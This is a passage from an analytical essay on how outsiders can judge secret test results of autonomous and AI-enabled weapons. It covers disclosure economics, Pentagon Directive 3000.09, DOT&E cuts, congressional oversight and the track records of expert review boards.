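Grossman and Milgrom each published the result in 1981. According to lecture slides from Duke University (2025), it requires that outsiders know the holder has the information and that disclosing it does not itself harm the holder. Disclosing information about a weapon does harm the holder, because the enemy reads it too.

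Let that cost be *c*. A holder with quality *x* gets *x* − *c* by disclosing. By staying silent, it gets whatever quality outsiders expect of a silent weapon. There will be some threshold *T* at which a holder is indifferent. Every weapon below *T* stays silent, and those weapons have an average quality of *T*/2, so

*T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*

With a cost of 0.2, nobody discloses the quality of a weapon below 0.4. With a cost of 0.5, the threshold reaches 1 and nobody discloses anything. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, from a Stanford course on how companies release information, gives the general form of the equation. The Duke University slides show the same kind of threshold when quality follows a bell curve.

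If disclosure would do the holder 0.2 of harm, silence is still fairly strong evidence against a weapon, because weapons whose holders stay silent average only 0.2. If the harm is 0.5, silence gives an outsider no information. An outsider would have to know the harm to tell these cases apart, but the harm depends on what an enemy could do with the results, which is itself a secret. Suppose half of all holders face a harm of 0.2 and half face 0.5, and outsiders cannot tell which is which. If silent weapons average *v*, holders facing the lower harm stay silent below *v* + 0.2 and those facing the higher harm stay silent below *v* + 0.5. For *v* to be the average of all silent weapons, 2*v*² must equal 0.2² + 0.5², so *v* is about 0.38. An outsider who hears nothing should therefore lower their estimate only from 0.5 to 0.38, and some silent weapons score as high as 0.88.

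A state may also lose the most by revealing its best weapons, since an enemy who learned of them would start developing countermeasures. Coe and Vaynman cite research showing that a state may hide its military strength for this reason, even when hiding it leads to war.

Some holders are silent because they have nothing to disclose. Smith credits this variant to a 1985 paper by Dye. If disclosure is free but half of all holders have never measured the quality of their weapon, those that have measured it and found it below about 0.41 can stay silent and pass for holders that have not. Missing measurements seem quite likely with AI weapons, because an army may know its hit rate precisely and never have counted how often the software locks on to a civilian car. Failing to count these errors is hardly more reassuring than refusing to disclose them.

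Outsiders learn even less from a blanket policy of silence. In these models, disclosure does not change what outsiders think on average, so any harm it does is a pure loss, and a holder would do best to commit in advance never to disclose. An army that refuses to discuss the hit rate of any weapon is doing roughly that, and outsiders can infer nothing about a particular drone from its silence. The German armed forces weakened this position when they declined to discuss hit rates for security reasons and then announced a good one. If they go quiet about the next drone, people will reasonably wonder why. The Pentagon hid the reports on good and bad weapons alike, so Grazier's "proof positive" is too strong.

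All these models assume that the holder's disclosures are true, perhaps because an auditor checks them or because a false statement would bring a lawsuit. Few of the figures that militaries disclose have such a safeguard. If nobody can check a hit rate, the owner of a bad drone can claim 90% as easily as the owner of a good one, so the claim is little better as evidence than silence.

### Who benefits from the secret

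Because silence is such weak evidence, an armed force can use it to hide a failure at little risk. Even an honest force can keep too much secret, which is usually called *over-classification*. An official who releases a detail that gets a crew killed may lose their career, while hardly anyone will hear about a harmless fact that was withheld.

Even with full access, it can be hard to tell a protective secret from a self-serving one. In 1932 the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections partly because they might reveal how far its stocks of war material had run down. Exposure would have been embarrassing but also dangerous, because France was relying on a British promise to defend it and might have stopped believing in it. In the mid-1980s, by contrast, during talks on medium-range missiles, Soviet leaders decided that their own military opposed inspections mainly to cover up waste and incompetence,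 according to memoirs and Politburo records that Coe and Vaynman draw on. The Americans had meanwhile proposed narrower inspections, and the two sides signed a treaty in 1987.

Those leaders could overrule their generals, but members of Congress have had less success with the Pentagon's test reports. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote to the defence secretary about the removal of the reports (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They accept that some findings have to be classified, but the law also requires an unclassified version of the annual report, and they write that the removal "appears to be an attempt to avoid disclosure". POGO points to a second law, which requires the Pentagon to post such reports on a public website.

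In July the Pentagon also blocked a GAO report on the F-35 fighter, saying it contained "controlled unclassified information", a label for material that is sensitive but not secret. The practice predates the present administration. Defense Daily's *Warren Criticizes Pentagon’s Decision To Limit Details In Public Report* describes a dispute under Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin, when the department restricted the more specific version of the test report to officials and lawmakers.

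The choice of which facts to withhold can give an outsider some idea of the motive. If an army publishes its number of trials and its rate of false alarms but withholds the results from trials in fog, that is consistent with a concern for security. Publishing a hit rate without the number of flights is harder to defend on security grounds, although the omission may only be an oversight.

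## Independent testers and legislators

Secret test records are usually open to a few institutions that neither built the weapon nor want to buy it. In the United States, these include a testing office inside the Pentagon and some committees of Congress. If these institutions are trustworthy, outsiders can rely on their conclusions without the evidence being revealed to an enemy. How much trust they deserve depends on which weapons they review and what they can do when the results are bad.

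### Which weapons need senior approval

The Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this phrase refers to broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require anyone to control it by hand.

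Every weapon under the directive has to go through realistic testing, but only some also need approval from senior officials. A few questions settle which:

1. Does the directive apply at all? It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, munitions that an operator guides by hand, and anything that is not a weapon system.
2. Can the weapon, in any of its modes, select and engage targets by itself? If it only engages targets that an operator has selected, it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior approval.
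3. Is it a purely defensive weapon that an operator supervises and can stop? It needs no senior approval if it engages objects rather than people, and does so to protect a base, a crewed vehicle or ship, or a deployed drone.
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, as a jammer does? If so, it is exempt too.
5. Does an earlier approval cover it? A new version needs fresh approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what the officials approved.

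The HX-2 would not need senior approval under the American directive because it is semi-autonomous as its Ukrainian crew uses it. The Harpy would need approval because it attacks any enemy radar it finds, and the directive does not count a general class of targets as a target the operator has selected. It does count a particular formation of enemy tanks, so Ukraine's drones could be semi-autonomous if their pilots launch them at a known column and let the software pick the vehicle. Software that ranks targets on a headquarters screen probably falls outside the directive, although its errors can kill just as many people.

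The service that develops a weapon applies these tests itself. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice, and the department's purchasing rules are supposed to require it to document any exemption it relies on, but nobody has to show that document to an outsider. A service that wants to avoid the review therefore has some incentive to describe its weapon as semi-autonomous, and the public would have trouble finding out whether the description was fair.

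### What the senior officials check

A weapon that does need approval goes to senior officials twice, with one change of signatory in between.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
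| Human judgment | A design that allows it | A demonstration that the system, training and procedures allow it |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests, including enemy action | Assessment under those conditions, and proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly |
| Failures | A design that limits their likelihood and consequences | Safety and security measures in place, with monitoring for changes in use, data or surroundings |
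| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

The officials must also check, before development, that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate or other numerical threshold. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The under secretary for research and engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. An outsider who learns of an approval therefore knows that three officials found the risk acceptable, but not whether they accepted 1 wrong attack in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

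All three signatories work for the Secretary of Defense, and one of the under secretaries who approve fielding is in charge of buying weapons. The working group that advises them consists entirely of federal employees and serving members of the armed forces. Under the standard of verification used here, the whole procedure counts as the holder checking itself.

The review still has some value. The three officials run separate offices with different interests, and any one of them can refuse, so one supporter cannot get a weapon approved alone. Someone must also write down what the weapon is for, where it may be used and how it was tested, and a later investigator can ask for that record.

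In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials involved can ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review. If the waiver is granted, the weapon must still be tested, but officials outside the service no longer have to confirm that the tests were good enough. For many weapons, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, is the only other body that could confirm this.

### An office that answers to the Secretary

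Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after complaints that the armed services were evaluating their own weapons. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, the president appoints the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The director advises the Secretary of Defense directly, without going through the officials who develop and buy weapons, and has a right to see the Defense Department's test data.

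For the most expensive programmes, the director approves the plan for operational tests before they begin. These programmes cannot move to full production until the director has reported on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The director cannot veto a purchase, but the report goes to Congress as well as the Secretary, so the defence committees will know if the Secretary buys a weapon that failed its tests.

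Directive 3000.09 gives DOT&E additional duties specific to autonomy. The office oversees the standards for operational tests and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. It also evaluates whether autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons have been tested rigorously enough, including semi-autonomous weapons that are exempt from senior approval. But this last duty covers only weapons "under DOT&E oversight", meaning the major programmes and any others on a list the office keeps. If a drone is not on the list, the military service that wants it also judges its tests.

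In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its civilian staff and drop any functions that were redundant or not required by statute. The office had 89 authorised civilian positions that month, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing*, which Congress's auditors at GAO published on 30 June 2026. The team covering land and expeditionary warfare went from 19 positions to 4 and then 5, and the cyber team went from 10 to 5 and then 9.

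The office oversaw 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year and 173 in 2025, a fall of about 35%. GAO says that several factors contributed, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. The arithmetic does suggest why a smaller office would want a shorter list. With 89 positions and 265 programmes, there were about three programmes for each civilian position. Had the list stayed the same, 45 positions would have meant almost six each. With 173 programmes, it is just under four. (These sums ignore military staff and the contractors who do much of the analysis.)

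The auditors also asked which programmes the office has to oversee. The statute's strongest protections apply to major programmes, which mostly qualify by cost. The *middle tier of acquisition* is a fast track for prototypes and equipment that the Pentagon wants to field within about five years. GAO asks Congress to consider whether to explicitly require DOT&E to oversee fast-track programmes and others below the major category, including classified ones. This matters for autonomous weapons because a service would want to buy cheap drones with frequently updated software quickly and in batches. Those drones could kill many people even if the programme never cost enough to qualify as major.

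GAO also asks whether DOT&E needs more secure workspace to oversee classified programmes. Even an evaluator with the right clearance cannot read a secret test report at an ordinary desk, and special access programmes have stricter rules about rooms and computers. If there are too few suitable rooms, some evaluators who are entitled to see the evidence will have to wait for it or do without. The auditors also suggest that the Pentagon, which currently relies on a contractor to manage its digital test data, may need its own repository. Anyone rechecking a safety claim years later will need those records.

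So the office is independent of the people who run weapons programmes, but much less independent of the Secretary. The law protects its existence and some of its duties, but Hegseth removed two-thirds of its authorised civilian positions with a memorandum. The Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

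DOT&E's record is still a reason to trust it. For 25 years, its public reports described faults in weapons that its own department was buying. Testers who publish results their employer dislikes are more believable when they report a success. Those reports are no longer on the public website, so people outside the department have less evidence for judging the office, just as its capacity has shrunk.

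### What Congress is entitled to know

Congress has used its annual defence acts to require three kinds of information about Directive 3000.09, which the Congressional Research Service lists in its primer of March 2026:

- notice of any change to the directive within 30 days, with a description and the reasons (from the act for fiscal 2024)
- a comprehensive report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, every year through 2029 (from the act for fiscal 2025)
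- notice of any waiver issued under the directive (from the act for fiscal 2026)

With all three, a member of a defence committee would know whether the rules had changed, which autonomous weapons had been approved and deployed, and which had skipped the review. They might still not know how often those weapons picked the wrong target. They might also not hear about a drone that its service classed as semi-autonomous, because it would never have gone to senior officials for approval.

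Legislators also receive notice of changes too late to prevent them. A committee that dislikes a new version of the directive can hold hearings, withhold funding or pass a law, but the new rules can apply in the meantime.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how well any of this works. The primer, written for members of Congress, does not give the number of approvals, refusals or waivers, or say whether the annual reports have arrived. More than a year after Congress asked for those reports, the primer still says that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons or is developing them. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. Voters cannot tell whether the committees have received all of the reports or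 none.

The Pentagon could easily fix part of this by publishing how many weapons it reviewed each year, how many it refused and how many received a waiver, without naming any of them. Those totals would be almost useless to an enemy, but outsiders would learn a fair amount from them, particularly if the number of refusals was always zero.

### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. DefenseScoop reports that the memorandum reverses several Biden-era oversight requirements. It also gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires annual reviews after that because AI capabilities change so quickly.

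A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth about the rewrite. He worried that a 90-day deadline left too little time to analyse the risks, and he quoted the memorandum's aim of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Much of his letter concerns American troops and their allies rather than civilians in enemy territory. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including when decision-support systems recommend the targets, and whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons stationed in or passing through their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a new Pentagon body, had staff dedicated to preventing and responding to civilian harm.

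Gallego's questions were sensible, and he gave Hegseth two weeks to answer, but an individual senator cannot compel a reply to a letter. A committee can issue a subpoena, but it normally needs the support of the majority party, which in 2026 was also the president's.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No new version of the directive appears to have become public by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the best public guide to the rules. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have changed the directive without publishing it. In the second case, the defence committees should have had notice within 30 days, and everyone else would be relying on rules that no longer apply.

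A revised directive could change which weapons need senior approval without changing the approval procedure, because the definitions determine which weapons go through it. For example, a slightly wider definition of "semi-autonomous" would exempt more weapons even if the directive kept every signature and test in the table above. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the definitions rather than starting again. The glossary is probably the best place to start when comparing the old directive with its replacement.

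*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth proposed a new command for autonomous warfare and that an internal memo set deadlines for it two months later.

### The case for speed

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum presents faster adoption as a response to "surging demand" from the armed forces. It does not present this as a choice between speed and safety, and it says that fielded systems should be robust, steerable and controllable, with clear lines of accountability.

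There is a reasonable argument for hurrying, since soldiers may die for lack of a drone that is still in testing. Also, if an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, a year-long trial will produce results for jamming the enemy no longer uses. The services have their own operational testers, so a second set of evaluators in the Secretary's office can look like duplication, particularly to someone who has seen approval of a useful weapon take months.

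But nobody can tell whether hurrying is worthwhile without estimating the failure rate. Suppose that a new drone would save the lives of 20 soldiers a month, so 60 more soldiers would die during three more months of testing, and that the drone would carry out 10,000 attacks in its first year. If it locks on to civilian vehicles in 1 attack in 1,000, it would make about 10 wrong attacks that year, and most commanders would field it at once. If the rate is 1 in 50, it would make about 200, and waiting would probably be the right decision. These figures are invented, but a real decision has the same structure, and an army that skips the test doesn't know which case it is in.

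Gallego's letter also gives a military reason for caution. If an autonomous weapon kills an ally's soldiers or civilians, that ally may withdraw permission to use its bases or airspace. An adversary could try to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. The resulting delay could be much longer than the few months saved in testing.

Even a strong case for faster testing wouldn't justify telling Congress less, because a waiver notice takes an official about an hour and the weapon need not wait for it. A smaller testing office may not make anything faster either. DOT&E still has to approve test plans for the programmes on its list, and a team cut from 19 positions to 5 may well take longer to read them.

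### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

The directive's biggest weakness as a safeguard is that the Pentagon can rewrite it. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting much of it into law through its draft of the annual defence bill. The text largely follows a bill that two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, had introduced two days before the committee finished its draft, and the Republican majority accepted it. The senators also wanted to buy more autonomous weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, their draft largely endorses the Pentagon's enthusiasm for these weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

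The draft would make the senior review a legal requirement and set criteria for testing. It is also more specific than the directive about what "appropriate levels of human judgment" means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to supply adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

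DOT&E would have to make sure the systems work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. This is a large job for an office whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds, and the criteria will have little effect if the staff don't have time to apply them.

The most useful provision for checking safety claims may be an incident repository that would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially valuable because they are more common than disasters. An operator who stops a drone just before it hits a bus learns something about the software that a record of completed attacks would leave out.

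A list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate. Twelve lock-ons to civilian vehicles would be alarming in 500 attacks but much less so in 50,000. To calculate a rate, the Pentagon would need to record how often crews used each version of the software. Crews would also need to be able to report their own mistakes without fear of punishment, and a unit that reports many near misses may just be the most honest one. Congress will also need a right to see the repository if only the Pentagon can read it.

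None of this was law in early December. POGO reported in a September update that the House had passed its own version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate committee's version failed to reach the floor, on a vote of 50 to 46, so negotiators from the two chambers had to work largely from the House bill and the committee's draft.

On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took a procedural step towards passing the defence bill in one package with a temporary spending measure. Rosenberg and Rainey (2026) report in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* that Thune thought the text might come out that weekend, and that government funding was due to run out on 11 December. The public arguments were about money and the war with Iran. Under such a deadline, legislators can drop or keep a paragraph on incident reports in a very long bill without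 much discussion.

### A British committee without the secrets

In 2023 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British parliament, appointed a special committee on AI in weapon systems, which worked mainly from public evidence. In its report, *Proceed with Caution*, published that December, the committee said it wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep these weapons under human control throughout their life, and give parliament enough information to scrutinise its policy. The committee accepted that some of that information was sensitive, but warned ministers against using secrecy to avoid accountability.

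The government replied in early 2024. It repeated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, but it declined to adopt an official definition. Without one, the assurance is very hard to check. The American directive has many gaps, but someone who knows how a weapon works can use the directive's glossary to argue that the Pentagon has misclassified it.

The Lords committee could speak freely in public because it held few secrets. For the same reason, it could examine the government's policy much more easily than the performance of any weapon. It also had little leverage, because the Lords do not control defence spending and a special inquiry committee ceases to exist once it has reported, so it could not return a year later to ask what had changed. Britain has no close counterpart to DOT&E, which has a statutory duty to send test findings to legislators.

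American committees have the opposite difficulty, because they can obtain secret results but cannot freely discuss them.

### Whether secret briefings are worth much

Critics of secret oversight argue that the few legislators who receive briefings don't know enough to judge what they hear, and couldn't tell anyone if they did. Senator Jay Rockefeller's experience supports them. In 2003, when he was the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, he attended a briefing on a secret programme of surveillance without warrants. Afterwards he sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could not evaluate the programme, let alone endorse it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and was not allowed to consult his staff. He kept a copy, and the public learned of the letter only after the press revealed the programme in 2005.

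Another senator, Ron Wyden, understood a different surveillance programme well enough to object. In 2011 he told the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry when they found out how the government was secretly interpreting the Patriot Act, but could not say what the interpretation was. Americans found out two years later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the bulk collection of telephone records.

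The lack of expertise is the easier problem to solve. A member of Congress doesn't need to understand a neural network to ask how many test flights there were, how many the testers left out, and how often the software locked on to something civilian. For harder questions, members can turn to committee staff with clearances, GAO's auditors and DOT&E. The 2025 cuts to DOT&E are another reason to worry, because they weakened the office that explains test results to people who are not engineers.

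Rockefeller could not get that help because of the rules on who could know about the programme. The same could happen with the most closely held weapons, since the Secretary may restrict some details to at most a dozen members. The objection is much weaker for an ordinary secret test report.

The US Constitution protects what members of Congress say in the course of their legislative work, which gives them more freedom to object than critics sometimes suggest. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing, and the Supreme Court later held that he could not be prosecuted for doing so. Hardly anyone follows his example, partly because members who reveal secrets can expect to lose access to them and may face discipline from colleagues. Some information also should stay secret, such as the conditions in which a drone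 fails.

Legislators can also act without explaining their reasons. The Bundestag's budget committee capped spending on the German drones without publishing a hit rate. Congress can withhold money from a weapon or require more tests before the next purchase. Relations between Congress and the Pentagon have been openly bad for much of the past year, as Field (2026) notes in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, so members are clearly willing to quarrel with the department. But a legislator's district may have a factory that makes the weapon, or their party leader may want to avoid a dispute, and outsiders cannot tell how much either influenced a vote taken after a secret briefing.

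Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a weapon's secret test results are bad. Suppose also that a well-briefed legislator would complain in public half the time if the results were bad, and 5% of the time if they were good. If the legislator says nothing, the chance of bad results falls to about 12%. If secrecy makes the legislator five times less likely to complain, whether the results are good or bad, silence lowers the chance only to about 19%, so it is almost no evidence that the results are good. A complaint raises the chance to about 71% with or without secrecy.

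An outsider should therefore take a warning like Wyden's seriously even when it comes without details, and should be reassured very little by a committee's silence. Silence would be more informative if the committee routinely stated whether it had seen the number of trials and failures for a named weapon, and whether it was satisfied. The Pentagon could agree to that without releasing the figures. Members would need to be able to bring someone who understood the tests, which Rockefeller was not allowed to do.

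## Review boards with security clearance

In the spring of 1990, scientists at America's nuclear weapons laboratories recommended that the Air Force stop loading the SRAM-A missile onto bombers waiting on the runway. They also wanted urgent changes to the nuclear artillery shells in Europe. The members of the House Armed Services Committee could hardly judge how a warhead would behave in a fire, so they appointed a panel of three physicists. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the panel. John Foster had run one of the laboratories, and Charles Townes had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser.

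This arrangement is *delegated inspection*: people who may not examine something appoint someone who may, and rely on a public summary of the findings. It gets a trustworthy person in front of the evidence without showing the enemy anything. But outsiders still have to trust the board, whose members may have worked for the armed forces or their suppliers for decades. How much that trust is worth depends on:

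- who appoints the members, and whether the same people want the weapon approved
- what evidence the members have a right to see
- whether they know the technology well enough to notice what is missing
- whether they can order new tests or only read about old ones
- whether a member who disagrees can publish a dissent
- how long they serve, and who can remove them

### What an approval is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that a targeting system is safe, meaning that it fails no more often than its holder claims. A lenient board passes 95% of safe systems and 60% of unsafe ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, it would pass 665 of the 700 safe ones and 180 of the 300 unsafe ones, so about 79% of the systems it approved would be safe. A strict board that passes the same share of safe systems but only 10% of unsafe ones would pass 665 safe systems and 30 unsafe ones, so about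 96% of the systems it approved would be safe.

| Board | Safe systems it passes | Unsafe systems it passes | Chance the system is safe after approval | Chance the system is safe after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 95% | 60% | 79% | 23% |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 96% | 11% |

Outsiders can learn little from the lenient board's approval, but they should treat its rejection as strong evidence that a system is unsafe, because the board rejects unsafe systems eight times as often as safe ones.

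No board can publish these percentages, because calculating them would require a long record of systems whose safety later became clear. An outsider who thinks a board is equally likely to be strict or lenient should raise their confidence that a system is safe from 70% to about 86% after the board approves it. To make a better estimate, they need to know who sat on the board and what those people saw.

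### Who chooses the members

The Drell panel answered to legislators, who had no stake in promoting a particular warhead. At a public hearing in December 1990, it presented findings that were uncomfortable for the government. The panel found that some warheads carried a higher risk of accidental detonation than officials had believed, and it questioned the design of the newest warhead for the Trident submarine missile. By 1995, the Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigned for disarmament, considered the panel's concerns mostly resolved in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, partly because the government had retired older weapons.

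People still drew different lessons from the panel's work. In June 1991, a peer asked the British government about Trident, and a minister told the House of Lords that the panel had not found American weapons unsafe and that all three members had testified that the stockpile was safe (Hansard, 1991). Both accounts can be accurate, because "safe" had no numerical definition. Congress also asked Ray Kidder, a physicist at one of the laboratories, for a separate assessment of nuclear testing and safety, which the Federation of American Scientists has published. Legislators could therefore compare two expert opinions, which people who rely on a single board cannot do.

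Foster had been involved in a much less successful review. In 1975 he sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose members believed that the intelligence agencies were underestimating Soviet nuclear forces. The board persuaded George Bush, then director of Central Intelligence, to let outside experts go through the agencies' secret data in 1976 and write competing assessments. People remember the outsiders as Team B, but there were three teams, two on technical questions and one, under the historian Richard Pipes, on Soviet objectives.

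In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence praised the technical teams, which had a useful exchange with the agencies' analysts. The committee was much harder on the team under Pipes, which represented only one segment of opinion, and concluded that the team's composition had made the outcome "predetermined". Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise a camouflage for political pressure on the estimate.

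Team B had excellent access and its members knew their subject, but its verdict tells an outsider nothing if it would have been the same whatever the files contained. If a board is as likely to condemn a safe system as an unsafe one, its condemnation should not change the outsider's 70% estimate. Approval from a board that approves everything should not change it either.

The senators chose not to judge whose estimates were right, and Team B still has admirers. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprinted Team B's report with an introduction arguing that some of the analytical faults the report attacked persist. The senators considered outside review legitimate, but they wanted future panels to be broadly representative and the officials who commissioned them to supervise them more closely. The Drell panel came closer to being representative, since Drell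 was a well-known supporter of arms control and Foster was not. When two such people sign the same report, it is hard to attribute the findings to their politics.

### A board full of insiders

The field of drones and targeting software is small, and most people who understand a given system have worked for its maker, its buyer or a laboratory that one of them pays. This can lead to *capture*, in which reviewers come to share the interests of the people they review. Even an honest consultant who hopes for another contract may give the engineers the benefit of the doubt.

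The inquiry into the Patriot air-defence system after the 2003 invasion of Iraq appears to have been vulnerable to capture. Patriot batteries had shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Two Pentagon officials, one of them the acting head of purchasing, asked the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, to assess the system's performance and the causes of these incidents. The task force included employees of the contractors General Dynamics and SAIC. Its government adviser, who came from the Army office responsible for missile-defence programmes, gave five of the seven briefings at its first meeting. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, briefed the members later.

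They also heard from the Army's inspector general, from Air Force investigators and from analysts at the Center for Naval Analyses, and their published summary was blunter than the membership list might suggest. The Defense Science Board (2005) did call Patriot's defence against missiles a "substantial success", because it had engaged all nine of the Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, probably destroying every one. But the task force also found that:

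- the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the members were "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it
- Patriot batteries shared too little information with other air defences, so a battery could be "very much alone"
- Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software

Patriot was designed for heavy missile attacks, in which most fast objects coming towards a battery would be hostile. In Iraq, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while the enemy fired nine missiles at the defended areas, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each hostile missile. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, having classified one as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radar. That is about one error per 20,000 sorties, but the two aircraft made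 up 18% of the eleven targets the summary describes Patriot firing at. The target recogniser that was right 99 times in 100 among tanks and wrong half the time in a town has the same problem.

Despite these connections, the board recommended giving operators more control, along with new software, displays and training, rather than blaming the crews. Employment by a contractor is therefore a reason to discount a board's praise, but not its criticism. The effect of the criticism is hard to trace because the task force finished its work in June 2004 and had no standing power to check later what the Army had changed.

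### Narrow terms of reference

An honest board can mislead people if someone else decides what it reviews. Something like this happened in a dispute over software for American missile defence.

Software from the contractor TRW was supposed to help an interceptor in space tell a warhead from decoys by their infrared signals. In February 1996, Nira Schwartz, an engineer at TRW, reported to the company that a planned addition to the software did not work, and demanded that TRW tell the Defense Department. TRW fired her the next month. In April she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person bring a fraud case on the government's behalf. She later extended the suit to cover TRW's account of a June 1997 test, in which a Boeing sensor flew past a mock warhead and several decoys. TRW claimed that its software had picked out the warhead when engineers ran it on the recorded signals.

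GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) describes how reviewers evaluated this claim. The first reviewer, a support contractor called Nichols Research, tested the software on 48 simulated attacks and judged it successful in 45, but used simple decoys and gave the software perfect knowledge of what to expect. Nichols did not use the flight data, although its engineers thought they could do so within two weeks of getting everything they needed.

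A Pentagon criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective and asked for an independent panel. The missile-defence office, whose programme was under suspicion, gave the job to a standing advisory group called the Phase One Engineering Team. The group's director picked five scientists from three government-funded research centres. They had two months and were to use "available data", which meant only about a third of the signals the sensor had collected, after Boeing and then TRW had processed them. The team received the results of 200 of the 1,000 simulations TRW had run to predict what the objects would look like.

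After about eight months the team reported that the software was well designed and that TRW had described the test accurately. It also warned that the software was fragile and might fail if the targets did not look as predicted. The Justice Department relied mainly on the two reviews when it decided in March 1999 not to join the lawsuit.

GAO's auditors concluded that neither review had proved or disproved TRW's claim about the flight data. One of the five scientists defended the team's use of the company's data on the grounds that Schwartz had not accused anyone of tampering with it. That defense was fair given the question the team had to settle, but someone deciding whether to rely on the interceptor would have asked a broader question and wanted the raw signals.

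In 2000, Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argued that the data contradicted the official account, and the Pentagon responded by classifying a letter he had sent to the White House. Two of the five scientists worked at Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs, so Postol was also challenging his own university. Officials of the National Academy of Sciences and the American Physical Society told GAO that the team were "insiders" who were unlikely to be very critical, and that they would have included known critics on the panel. The official who had commissioned the review replied that he wanted people who already understood the subject, and the two societies conceded that their approach would probably have taken longer.

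A second board's review adds little when it relies on the same data as the first. If two lenient boards made their mistakes independently, approval by both would raise the outsider's estimate from 70% to about 85%. But if the second board works from the data that misled the first, the estimate should stay close to the 79% reached after one approval.

A narrow mandate can do as much damage as a lenient board. Suppose that half of all unsafe systems have faults outside a strict board's terms of reference, and the board passes those as readily as it passes safe systems. It then passes about 53% of unsafe systems, and the chance that an approved system is safe falls from 96% to 81%. The board can easily address this by publishing its terms of reference and a list of what it did not examine, neither of which would help an enemy much. GAO published this information for the earlier reviewers. It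 also went beyond their data on one point by hiring sensor experts at Utah State University, who traced most of the sensor's false alarms to a noisy power supply. The sensor produced more than 200 times as many false alarms as Boeing's requirement had allowed for, yet the company described its performance as "excellent".

Even GAO had to wait about four months for the missile-defence office to hand over key documents, including the Nichols evaluations. A review board can expect the same delay unless it has a guaranteed right to the files and a deadline for getting them.

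### Who releases the summary

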